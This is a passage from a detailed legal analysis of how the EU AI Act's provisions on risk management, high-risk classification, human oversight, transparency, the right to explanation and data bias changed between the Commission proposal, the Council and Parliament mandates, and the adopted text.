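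Recital 7 is more useful than recital 27 to a claimant who wants to use the guidelines to interpret the Act, because recital 27's principles apply "without prejudice to" the Act's binding requirements. Recital 7 concerns the high-risk rules themselves and says they should take the guidelines into account. If a provider and an authority disagreed about whether a system's oversight tools were "appropriate" under Article 14, the authority could cite recital 7 and then the guidelines' account of oversight, which includes the option of not using a system at all. The court would not have to follow the guidelines, but it could legitimately use them to interpret a vague word.

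A recital could not add the environment to Article 9, which requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court that added a fourth item from the preamble would be rewriting the article. A lawyer could instead argue that environmental protection is covered as a fundamental right, since Article 1 counts it among the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The Presidency assured the governments in January 2024 that later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, but its assurance does not bind a court. The greater difficulty for this argument is that the Charter's article on the environment is about EU policies and gives individuals no right to invoke.

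Standards committees have no duty to follow recital 27, though a consumer group with a seat on one can cite it when arguing over a draft. A standard on energy use would also lack the main incentive that other standards offer. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only with requirements in the Act, and the Act sets no energy requirement for high-risk systems.

Voluntary codes may have more legal force than they seem to. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that breaks a code it claims to follow can be found to have misled consumers, if the commitment is firm and verifiable. A promise to be "environmentally friendly", the phrase in recital 27, would probably be too vague, but a promise to keep a chatbot's energy use below a stated figure would be specific enough. Under Article 95, codes should have clear objectives and performance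 indicators.

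## Harm prevention as risk management for listed uses

Unlike environmental well-being, prevention of harm got its own binding article. Article 9, which kept its number in every draft, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. They must look for ways the product could hurt people, reduce those risks, and keep doing both for as long as the product is in use. The principle in the 2019 guidelines covered all AI and anyone it might harm. The legislators narrowed it in Article 9 by specifying which harms a provider must address. They narrowed it further in Article 6, which determines, together with the list of uses in Annex III, which providers must comply.

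### The steps of Article 9

Under the adopted text, the provider must identify the risks that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights when used as intended. It must then estimate how serious they are, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but could be expected. It must add any risks that come to light after sale and adopt measures to address the risks it has found. The provider first redesigns the system to remove risks, then adds controls for those that redesign cannot remove, and then gives deployers information and training. It must also test the system before sale against metrics set in advance.

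The table compares the main clauses in four versions. The wording of the three earlier texts comes from the Council of the European Union's September 2023 negotiating table. The proposal's numbers are in brackets where they differ.

| Clause of Article 9 | Proposal, 2021 | Council mandate, 2022 | Parliament mandate, 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), risks to identify | Known and foreseeable risks | Known and foreseeable risks "most likely to occur" to health, safety and fundamental rights | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law or the environment | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
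| 2(b), misuse | Estimate and evaluate the risks | Deleted | Moved into 2(a) | As in the proposal |
| 3 (none), limit on the risks | None | Only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce | None | The Council's limit |
| 5 (4), remaining risk | Judged acceptable; user informed | As in the proposal | Reasonably judged acceptable; deployer informed, with reasons | Judged acceptable |
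| 5(a) (4(a)), redesign | As far as possible | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible, with outside experts and stakeholders where relevant | As far as technically feasible |
| 6 (5), purpose of testing | Finding the best measures | Checking that the system works as intended | Finding the best measures and weighing them against the system's benefits | Finding the best measures |
| 9 (8), vulnerable people | Children | People under 18 | Children and vulnerable groups | People under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups |

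A known risk is one that the provider has already encountered, for example in tests or complaints. A reasonably foreseeable risk is one that a careful provider would anticipate, even if this provider didn't. The word "reasonably" came from Parliament and narrows the duty a little, since almost any harm is foreseeable with enough imagination. The Council's phrase "most likely to occur" would have narrowed it much more by selecting risks on probability alone, which would have let a provider leave out rare but severe ones.

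Read literally, the proposal was the broadest of the four texts, because its Article 9 did not specify which interests it protected. A court would probably have limited the article to health, safety and fundamental rights, the interests mentioned in the recitals. The Council added those three interests to the article, and the Act kept them.

### Acceptable to whom

Article 9 requires that residual risk, the risk that remains after all the measures, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges or set a threshold. In practice the provider judges, although an authority can disagree later. British workplace-safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which lets them stop once a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. The AI Act instead requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost,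 but a provider could still consider cost when judging what is "acceptable".

Engineers can compare the residual risk of an infusion pump with accident rates for other pumps. Fundamental rights have no comparable benchmark, and nobody has established what share of disabled applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. Smuha's objection to treating rights like safety hazards is strongest here. Parliament's mandate would at least have required providers to share their "reasoned judgements" with deployers, so that an employer could see why the provider thought a risk tolerable. The adopted Act requires the instructions to warn of circumstances that may lead to risks, but the reasoning stays in the technical file, which authorities can request.

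Parliament's text was stricter only in some respects. Its clause on testing required providers to weigh safety measures against the "potential benefits and intended goals" of the system, which a provider could have cited as a reason to do less. The negotiators dropped this requirement. They also dropped the involvement of outside stakeholders in redesign, one of the few places where the guidelines' call for participation might have become part of a binding article.

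### The Council's limit

Article 9(3) comes from the Council's sentence in row 229a of the September table. It limits the article to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The row was already marked green on 25 September, after ten technical meetings, and it was not among the three political topics in the Presidency's covering note. A significant limit on harm prevention therefore seems to have been agreed at staff level. Later edits widened the limit slightly, from the risks "referred to in this paragraph" to those in the whole article.

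There is a good case for limiting Article 9, since a provider does not run its customers' businesses and deployers also have duties. But the Act does not always make someone else responsible for the harms that Article 9 leaves out. An ordinary private employer, for example, does not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment.

How many risks the limit excludes from the article depends on its final words, about technical information. A provider can almost always write a warning. If a warning counts as mitigation, the article covers almost every risk, but the provider may be able to address many of them with warnings alone.

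### One hiring tool under four texts

For example, a provider might train a program on ten years of hiring decisions to score job applications and show a recruiter the best twenty. Recruitment software was on the high-risk list from the proposal onwards, so Article 9 would apply in all four versions, subject to the exemptions discussed below. The table entries are a reading of each text, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet and no court has interpreted them.

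| Harm | Proposal | Council mandate | Parliament mandate | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women score lower because past recruiters preferred men | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A rare fault gives no score to applications written with assistive software | Covered | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| An employer uses the scores to choose staff for redundancy | Covered | Covered only in the test of residual risk | Covered | Covered, but the duty to act is less clear |
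| Every large employer in a town buys the tool, and the same people fail everywhere | Probably covered | Doubtful | Covered | Doubtful |
| The tool uses a lot of electricity | Unclear | Not covered | Covered, if it poses a risk to the environment | Not covered |

Biased training data is the easy case because the provider knows about it from a large literature, it affects a fundamental right, and better data or a different design can reduce it. Article 10 deals with the data separately. Under the Council's "most likely" wording, a provider could have argued for leaving out the fault with assistive software because other risks were more probable.

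Using a scoring tool to select staff for redundancy is a foreseeable misuse, because an employer that already has the tool will be tempted to use it on its own staff. The Act requires the provider to evaluate that risk under point 2(b), but point 2(d) requires measures only against the risks identified under point 2(a), which covers only intended use. The September draft had referred to both (a) and (b). Paragraph 5 still requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, so the better reading is that it must act on the misuse risk, though a provider could argue otherwise from the wording of point 2(d).

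Article 9(3) most plausibly excludes the case of the town, where one program shuts someone out of the whole local job market. Parliament's list included "equal access and opportunities", which fits this harm. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced through the system's design or through technical information. The provider cannot control its customers' purchasing decisions by redesigning the program, and an employer that reads a warning cannot change what other employers buy.

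### The list of uses

Article 6 of the Commission's proposal classified AI as high-risk if it was in a regulated product that needed an outside assessment or had a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses fell into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. A system with a listed use was high-risk regardless of how much it contributed to the decision.

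The negotiators added some uses to the list. The Commission had exempted small providers that built credit-scoring software for their own use. The Council kept an exemption for small firms and added another for software that sets life and health insurance prices. In September 2023 the Presidency asked the governments to drop both, arguing that the effect on people's rights would not depend on the company's size, and neither is in the Act. Parliament got exam-monitoring software onto the list, but not its proposed entry on eligibility for housing, electricity and internet access. The negotiators added a few uses because Parliament had wanted to ban them.

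The September draft used Parliament's wording for the hiring entry, but the Act uses the Council's, which covers tools that "analyse and filter job applications". The difference is small because both versions begin with recruitment in general.

### Two filters

The Council adopted an exemption for listed systems before Parliament did. Under the Council's December 2022 mandate, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. The mandate's recital gave document management and translation for information as examples. Parliament was working on a similar idea by 26 January 2023, when negotiators discussed a text under which a system could count as high-risk if it presented a risk of harm, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*.

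Parliament's final version reversed the Council's starting point by making a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm, judged by severity, intensity, probability and duration together. This made it easier to argue that a system was exempt, but Parliament added a check that the Council's filter lacked. A provider claiming exemption had to send the national authority a reasoned notification, perhaps one page long, and the authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling in the meantime, but risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

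The compromise of September 2023 combined the two. Listed systems were high-risk by default, as in the Council's text, and the provider decided whether an exception applied. There were three exceptions:

- the system performs "a narrow procedural task of low complexity";
- it confirms or improves a minor factor in a human assessment without replacing that assessment;
- it does preparatory work for such an assessment.

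A listed system could avoid high-risk classification by meeting any one of these conditions. The provider had to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but did not have to notify an authority and wait for a possible objection. Authorities could carry out checks and order corrections.

### A lenient Parliament

Before the October trilogue, the Presidency told the governments that one difference remained on classification. Parliament wanted to change the three criteria "to allow the provider more flexibility". Parliament was looser than the Council on substance, though stricter on procedure, which does not fit the usual picture of a strict Parliament and a lenient Council. The evidence for the demand is the Presidency's account, not Parliament's, but the Presidency had little reason to invent it, because it was asking the governments for room to meet it. Parliament's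 own "significant risk" condition also points the same way.

The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, did not settle which systems would count as high-risk, but it approved the requirements for such systems, as Agence Europe's *AI Act* reported. A Council of the European Union note of 17 October shows that the Presidency planned to return with the mandate and "some flexibilities" that the ambassadors had given it on 29 September. The two sides reached agreement on 24 October.

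The adopted Article 6(3) has four exceptions instead of three:

- a narrow procedural task, now without "of low complexity";
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparatory work for an assessment.

The extra exception and the shorter wording of the procedural exception suggest that the Council gave Parliament the flexibility it wanted. They don't prove it, because governments that favoured a lighter law had their own reasons to accept these changes.

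### The legal paper and the profiling rule

Between the two trilogues, news reports mentioned an opinion by Parliament's legal office on the filter. Schmalenberger (2023) publicly requested the document in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* and was told that no formal opinion existed, only an informal paper of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which Parliament then published. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that the leading members of Parliament afterwards revised the filter but kept it despite the legal office's criticism.

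The Act's strongest safeguard against misuse of the filter is the rule that a listed system which profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work. The legal paper cannot be the origin of this rule either, because the rule was already in the draft of 25 September, eighteen days earlier. The idea appeared before that in the Council's 2022 recital, under which profiling "should not typically be considered of accessory nature". A non-binding presumption in a recital thus became a binding rule, the opposite of what happened to the general principles. The September text was a compromise between the two institutions, and the table does not show which of them asked for the change.

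Under the profiling rule, a program that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because it evaluates people using their personal data. Software that only converts CVs to a common layout would probably be exempt. The rule is harder to reconcile with the exception for pattern detection. The Act's recitals illustrate that exception with software that checks whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern, but one could argue that such software profiles the teacher.

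### Evasion and proportionality

In September 2023, before the compromise, Aszódi (2023) and 118 organisations asked the legislators to restore the Commission's Article 6 in a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They objected that a company subject to the law would decide by itself whether the law applied to it. This was accurate for the Council's filter but less accurate for Parliament's, which included a three-month review. They also blamed lobbying by large technology companies, a claim that can't be tested using the negotiating tables.

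In reply, the filter can be defended as proportionate. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*, the filter answered concerns that the high-risk category might be too broad. Without it, the CV converter would need the same risk management, documentation and conformity assessment as the program that ranks applicants, though the converter could hardly cause the same harm. The safeguards are the profiling rule, the written assessment, registration (Article 49, draft Article 51) and an authority's power to reclassify a system (Article 80, draft Article 65a). A provider that misclassifies a system to escape the requirements can be fined.

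Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an early analysis on a constitutional law blog, calls the final filter a considerable improvement on earlier versions, mainly because of registration, but predicts that companies will stretch the meaning of "preparatory task". It also points to automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion. A recruiter who gets a sorted pile of applications may never reach the bottom, even if the sorting was only preparation. Authorities with few staff may also not give priority to systems that providers have declared harmless. The analysis would have preferred providers to apply for a waiver, so that the authority decides before the system goes on sale. Authorities would then have to review every harmless CV converter. Parliament's notification procedure was a middle way, but the negotiators dropped it.

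The effect of the filter for listed uses depends largely on how narrowly authorities read its four exceptions. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on classification until 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the term "safety component" for products, but left the filter unchanged.

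Registration works best against honest mistakes. A provider that registers has to name the exception it relies on and summarise its reasons, which an inspector can then check. Entries for policing and border control are in a non-public part of the database that only authorities can see. A provider determined to evade the rules can choose not to register, and an authority would then have to discover the system another way, perhaps through a complaint from a rejected applicant who had found out about the software.

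## Oversight, transparency and fairness as design requirements

A provider whose system is high-risk under Article 6 must build it to the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Three of these come directly from the guidelines' list of seven requirements: human oversight (Article 14), transparency (Article 13) and the examination of data for bias (Article 10). The first draft already made all three mandatory, and their article numbers never changed. The guidelines started from the people a system affects. The drafters addressed these articles to the provider because a product-safety law needs someone who can change the product, and that choice explains much of what each value gained or lost. The wording of the drafts comes from the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the four-column document of 24 November.

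### Human oversight

In the guidelines, oversight protected human autonomy, and a machine alone was not to decide anything that affected people significantly.

| Text | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Informed decisions by the people affected; a human in the loop, on the loop or in command; the option of not using AI |
| Proposal, 2021 | Design that lets people oversee the system, "fully" understand it, override it and stop it; two people confirm a biometric match |
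| Council mandate, 2022 | Overseers only need to "understand" the system; the two people check separately, with an exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum |
| Parliament mandate, 2023 | Overseers "sufficiently" understand the system and have AI literacy, support and authority; the system halts safely; the two people are competent and trained |
| Adopted Article 14 | Overseers "properly" understand the system; oversight matches its risks, autonomy and context; the system halts safely; two separate checks by competent people, with the Council's exemption |

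Article 14 is much more precise than the guidelines. The system must let its overseers do five things, each of which an engineer can design for: understand its relevant capacities and limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, decide not to use it or overrule it, and stop it. The change from "fully" to "properly" understanding the system also makes sense, because not even the developers of a large neural network fully understand it. Article 26 (draft Article 29) then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

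The five abilities come from the Commission's proposal, and neither mandate removed any of them. The 41 words that introduce them are identical in the columns for the Council's mandate of December 2022 and Parliament's of June 2023, so Parliament's drafters probably copied the Council's version, or both copied an earlier one. The label "Council Mandate" on that row is right about the wording, but the two institutions did not disagree about it. Parliament's own contributions include the safe halt and the idea that oversight should depend on a system's risks and context.

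The option of not using AI survived every draft, but it now belongs to the deployer's overseer, who can decide under Article 14 not to use the system "in any particular situation". The Act gives a job applicant no right to insist that a person assess the application instead. Article 14 also does not address whether an employer should score applicants by machine at all.

The European Parliament tried to keep more of the original idea. Its *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023) included a recital under which AI should "not substitute human autonomy". The corresponding recital 6 of the agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024), describes AI as a tool for people that should increase human well-being, but omits the phrase about autonomy. Parliament also wanted Article 14 to mention solely automated decisions with legal or similarly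 significant effects. The negotiators dropped this, which left such decisions to the GDPR.

### Can people oversee a machine?

The clause on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestions, is among the most stable in the Act, since all three institutions used the same words. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, but awareness does not ensure that they resist it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score. The book also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

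Several legal scholars and computer scientists doubt the premise of Article 14 that people can oversee AI systems effectively. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up researcher Ben Green's objection that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms without examining whether they can. According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know that a human takes part in the decision. If so, oversight that catches few errors could still increase trust in the system, which would be worse than people knowing that it has no oversight.

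*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14's requirement that systems be "effectively overseen" to mean that a human must be able to override the system, but need not be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a good case that this requirement can protect people better than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Read literally, the GDPR rule is satisfied if a person takes part in each decision, even a clerk who approves every output without reading it. A supervisor who does not approve individual decisions, but notices when the system goes wrong and can stop it, may do more good. This argument depends on the supervisor noticing, which the experiments put in doubt.

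Researchers have begun to turn Article 14 into questions that auditors can use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) does this clause by clause for recruitment software. Its questions on automation bias include whether the designers used friction (steps that deliberately slow the user down) or "learning to defer" (the system passes some cases to a person), whether the software shows several alternatives rather than a single prediction, and whether more than one person oversees each case. An auditor can answer such questions from design documents and training records without finding out how many errors the overseers catch. Planting known mistakes among the recommendations and counting the corrections would test this directly, but Article 14 does not require such a test or set a minimum score.

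The deployer also has to do much of the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) examines a hiring system that transcribes applicants' answers and then evaluates them. The main risk is that the transcription makes more errors for some applicants, so that the evaluation misjudges them. The paper proposes three layers of oversight. A recruiter can ignore the evaluation and judge an applicant independently. A second overseer monitors the whole system and can stop the evaluation module. A compliance overseer can also stop the module and suggest ways to fix unfairness. A provider can supply the stop button, but only the employer, as the deployer, can staff the three layers, and Article 26 leaves it considerable freedom in how to do so.

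### Two people and a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the strictest oversight rule in the Act. It covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. Parliament added that both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Council added that they must check "separately".

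The word "separately" matters because a second check adds much less when the first one influences it. As a hypothetical example, suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two checkers judge independently, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second sees the first's answer and goes along with it six times out of ten, the pair will confirm six in a hundred. Under Article 12, the system's logs must also identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector can find out who confirmed a wrong match.

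The same Council amendment exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are likely to be the main users of remote identification, so the exemption could cover a large share of the cases for which the Commission wrote the rule. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems.

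In November 2023 the exemption was in square brackets, and the Presidency listed it in its note among the police exceptions it wanted to keep. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) confirms that the deal preserved them all. The Council's wording therefore made the rule stricter but narrowed its scope.

### Transparency

In the guidelines, transparency came from the principle of explicability.

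| Text | Transparency | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Traceable systems; explained decisions; notice that one is dealing with AI | The people concerned |
| Proposal, 2021 | Output that users can interpret; instructions for use | The user (later "deployer") |
| Council mandate, 2022 | As in the proposal, with more technical detail in the instructions | The user |
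| Parliament mandate, 2023 | All available technical means to make output interpretable | The provider, the user and, through the user, the person affected |
| Adopted Article 13 | The proposal's general duty, with longer instructions | The deployer |

The shift happened in the Commission's proposal, before the negotiations. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) called the proposal's version of explainability "compliance-oriented" because it served the person supervising the system and the authorities reading the technical documentation.

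Parliament tried to bring affected people back in by adding a definition to Article 13. Providers had to use every technical means available in the state of the art to make the output interpretable, and users had to understand the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. The draft agreement of November 2023 deletes this definition and notes that most of it can go to a recital (recital 72, draft recital 47). That recital now covers how deployers should understand a system and choose the right one, but it does not cover explaining decisions to anyone else, which was the only part of Parliament's definition that concerned affected people.

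Parliament wanted the instructions for use to state "the degree to which the AI system can provide an explanation". This would have required providers to disclose when a system could explain nothing. The adopted version requires information about a system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider of such a system can arguably leave this out.

Deployers gained useful information. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the computing resources the system needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. The Council added the first two, and both mandates included the third. But the Council also weakened an item that matters for fairness. The proposal required the instructions to state how the system performs for the people on whom the deployer will use it. They must now do so only "when appropriate", and for "specific"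 persons or groups. The row is labelled "Commission Proposal", although both qualifiers came from the Council. An employer with a legal duty not to discriminate would want to know how a tool performs for older applicants, but now depends on the provider to decide whether including that information is appropriate.

### The right to an explanation

Parliament set out a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision in a separate article, draft Article 68c, which became Article 86. Neither the proposal nor the Council mandate had a similar provision. CDT, a digital rights organisation, listed this right among the differences between Parliament and the Council. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the adopted wording of the first paragraph on its page *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

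| | Parliament, draft Article 68c | Adopted Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All high-risk systems | Listed uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Harm that the person believes has occurred | To health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being or other rights under the regulation | To health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | The role of the AI system, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
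| Relation to other EU law | In addition to the GDPR's rights | Only where EU law does not already give the right |

Article 86 very probably came from Parliament, since nobody else had proposed it. The Council seems to have accepted it early. The Council's September note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), lists draft Articles 60 to 68e as ready for confirmation with two exceptions, neither of which is the right to an explanation, so the right was not among the December bargains. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, remarks that the right entered the Act "relatively quietly". It had been narrowed to Annex III systems by 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors endorsed the text that *A Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces.

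For a rejected job applicant, the content row matters most. Parliament's version would have required the employer to disclose the data used in the decision. Under Article 86, it might be enough to say that software ranked the application 31st, that the recruiter read the first twenty, and that relevant experience counted for most. The applicant would learn how the employer used the software but not that the software had missed two years of experience. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. This reading would restore roughly what the negotiators cut. A court could accept it, because "clear and meaningful" is open to more than one reading, but a deployer will point to the deletion.

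The reach of Article 86 also depends on the GDPR, whose corresponding right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 extends to decisions that a person takes with the help of an AI system's output. This closes a gap, although the Court of Justice had already narrowed it in 2023 by treating a credit score as a decision in itself.

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that the two rights also cover different kinds of explanation. The GDPR's right should reveal the logic of the system, while Article 86 should reveal the human reasons for relying on it or not. The second kind should be easier to give and to follow. The same work suggests that courts could use the 2025 *Dun* judgment on the GDPR as a guide to what is relevant and understandable. In that case, the Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

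The right to an explanation is also partly circular. People ask for an explanation to find out whether and how an AI system affected them, but only those affected by a decision based on its output have the right to one, so they need to know part of the answer first. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems with listed uses to tell people when those systems help make decisions about them. Parliament's version also required deployers to mention the right to an explanation, but that duty now appears only in recital 93.

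Another weakness is enforcement. *The Right to Explanation*, an article critical of the new right, finds structural weaknesses in its enforceability and in accountability. The Act's article on penalties shows why. It lists the provisions whose breach can cost a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the 2024 text leaves out Article 86, so any fine for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

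### The right to complain

Article 85 (draft Article 68a) has a more mixed origin. The Council's 2022 mandate allowed any person or company to complain to a national authority, but provided only that the authority would handle the complaint under its own procedures. Parliament wanted people to be able to complain about a system that concerned them and be told about the complaint's progress and outcome. Draft Article 68b would then have let them challenge the authority's decision or failure to act in court.

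The adopted article largely combines Parliament's heading with the Council's content. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. This is broader than Parliament's text because a trade union, consumer group or competitor can complain about a system that has never assessed them. It is also weaker, because the Act gives the complainant no right to a reply.

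Draft Article 68b, one of the two exceptions in the September list, has no equivalent in the Act. People must rely on whatever remedies national law gives them against an authority that fails to act.

Before the October trilogue, BEUC urged negotiators to keep the consumer rights Parliament had proposed, including complaints and collective redress. Consumer organisations did get collective redress, through an amendment to the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets them sue on behalf of a group. This is weak evidence of BEUC's influence, because negotiators had provisionally agreed to the relevant articles by 25 September and Parliament already wanted them.

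### Fairness

Fairness in the guidelines covered bias, access and participation. Article 10 is about data sets.

| Text | Fairness |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | No unfair bias; equal access; participation of those affected |
| Proposal, 2021 | Examination of data for "possible biases"; data that are representative, error-free and complete; permission to use sensitive data against bias |
| Council mandate, 2022 | Only biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination; data error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" |
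| Parliament mandate, 2023 | Also biases that harm fundamental rights; a duty to detect, prevent and mitigate them; strict conditions for using sensitive data |
| Adopted Article 10 | Parliament's range of biases and its duty to act; the Council's "to the best extent possible"; sensitive data under six conditions |

The proposal required providers only to examine their data for bias. Read alone, that clause would have let a provider record a bias without correcting it. Parliament's wording prevailed, and Article 10(2)(g) now separately requires providers to prevent and mitigate bias. Parliament also drew attention to feedback loops. For example, if a hiring tool favours applicants from certain universities, the employer will hire more of them, and their records will become training data for the next version.

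Parliament's wording was not always stricter. It inserted "sufficiently" before "representative" and limited the search for gaps in the data to those that prevent compliance with the Act. It also wanted to let a provider without access to the data make the deployer responsible by contract, but the negotiators rejected this proposal. However, Parliament also wanted the quality rules to cover the data's labels explicitly. In a tool that learns from past hiring, the labels are recruiters' old decisions, and much of the bias would be in them. The adopted paragraph doesn't mention labels, although another point of the article covers labelling as a step in preparing data.

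The Act leaves out equal access and participation almost entirely. Parliament's version of Article 9 included "equal access and opportunities", and the phrase was still there in brackets in September 2023, but it is not in the Act. Accessibility for people with disabilities became binding in Article 16, but participation did not. Article 10 concerns data, so it does not cover every unfair system. For example, an employer may ask for a tool that predicts who will stay in a job for ten years without a break. Even if the tool predicts this accurately from good data, its goal would put people who take parental leave at a disadvantage. That would have to be addressed under Article 9 as a risk to fundamental rights.

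### Sensitive data and the limits of testing

To find out whether a tool rejects members of an ethnic minority more often, a provider needs to know who belongs to that minority. The GDPR generally forbids processing data about ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so bias on those grounds is easier to test for.

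The Commission and the Council were content with a general reference to safeguards. Parliament added the word "exceptionally" and a list of conditions, most of which are in the Act:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits the reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
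- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

The legislators changed the permission in Article 10(5) again in 2026. As adopted in 2024, it protects privacy well but makes repeated and independent testing difficult. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias has to collect them again to test the next version, and an outside auditor who wants to repeat the test counts, on a literal reading, as another party. The proposal had also allowed processing for "bias monitoring", but the adopted paragraph mentions only detection and correction. Because the paragraph permits this processing without requiring it, a provider may decide that collecting data on ethnic origin is too much trouble and look for bias in other ways.

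Even a provider with the data has no figure to aim at, because the AI Act prescribes no fairness metric or threshold. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes the American alternative, the four-fifths rule in federal guidance on employment discrimination. Under this rule, an employer's selection process is suspect if the selection rate for a protected group is below 80 percent of the majority group's. If a tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 40 of 200 women (20 percent), the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold. To challenge the same tool under the AI Act, an authority would have to argue that the provider's measures were not "appropriate".

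But the four-fifths rule is less reliable for small groups. If the tool shortlists 10 of 50 applicants from an ethnic minority, the rate is again 20 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 31 percent, a range that includes the 30 percent a majority group might have. The tool fails the rule, but the difference could be chance, which is why the American guidance also calls for further statistical analysis. Any numerical threshold in a European standard would have the same problem, and the smallest minorities would be the hardest to protect with it.

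A provider must also know which system its test results apply to. Ferrario gives the example of two face-recognition systems that a vendor offers to two airports. Both run on the same open-source models and have passed the same tests, but one is faster and has a different interface. The authorities treat them as the same system, while the vendor insists that they differ and charges more for the faster one. Ferrario argues that the Act gives auditors no criterion for deciding whether two systems are the same. The same problem arises when a vendor adjusts one recruitment tool for fifty employers. A bias test on the first version may not hold for the others, because each employer attracts a different mix of applicants.

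## Bans, police exemptions and the rights assessment negotiated as a package

Articles 9 to 15 set conditions for systems that companies may sell, while Article 5 prohibits certain practices. Article 5 is the nearest the Act comes to the "red lines" that the expert group softened into "concerns" before publishing its guidelines. Of the four uses the group had listed, the Act bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by the police, requires that people know when they are talking to a machine, and leaves autonomous weapons outside its scope.

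The list of bans was still not settled when the last trilogue began, and the negotiators dealt with it together with other provisions. In its note of 24 November 2023, the Presidency of the Council of the European Union told the ambassadors that Parliament's proposed fundamental rights impact assessment was "closely linked" to the bans and to the exceptions for the police.

The Presidency did not explain the link, but it is easy to infer. Parliament wanted to ban several uses of AI that governments wanted to keep for their police. Where governments refused a ban, Parliament could insist that the police first examine the effects on people's rights. Article 5(2) of the adopted Act makes this link by allowing the police to use live face recognition only after they have completed the rights assessment.

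The Presidency said the governments had "very limited" flexibility on the bans. It suggested accepting some of Parliament's bans in a reduced form and adding to the high-risk list several of the practices that would stay legal. It also proposed keeping almost all the police exceptions and offering Parliament a light version of the rights assessment.

### What Parliament added to the bans

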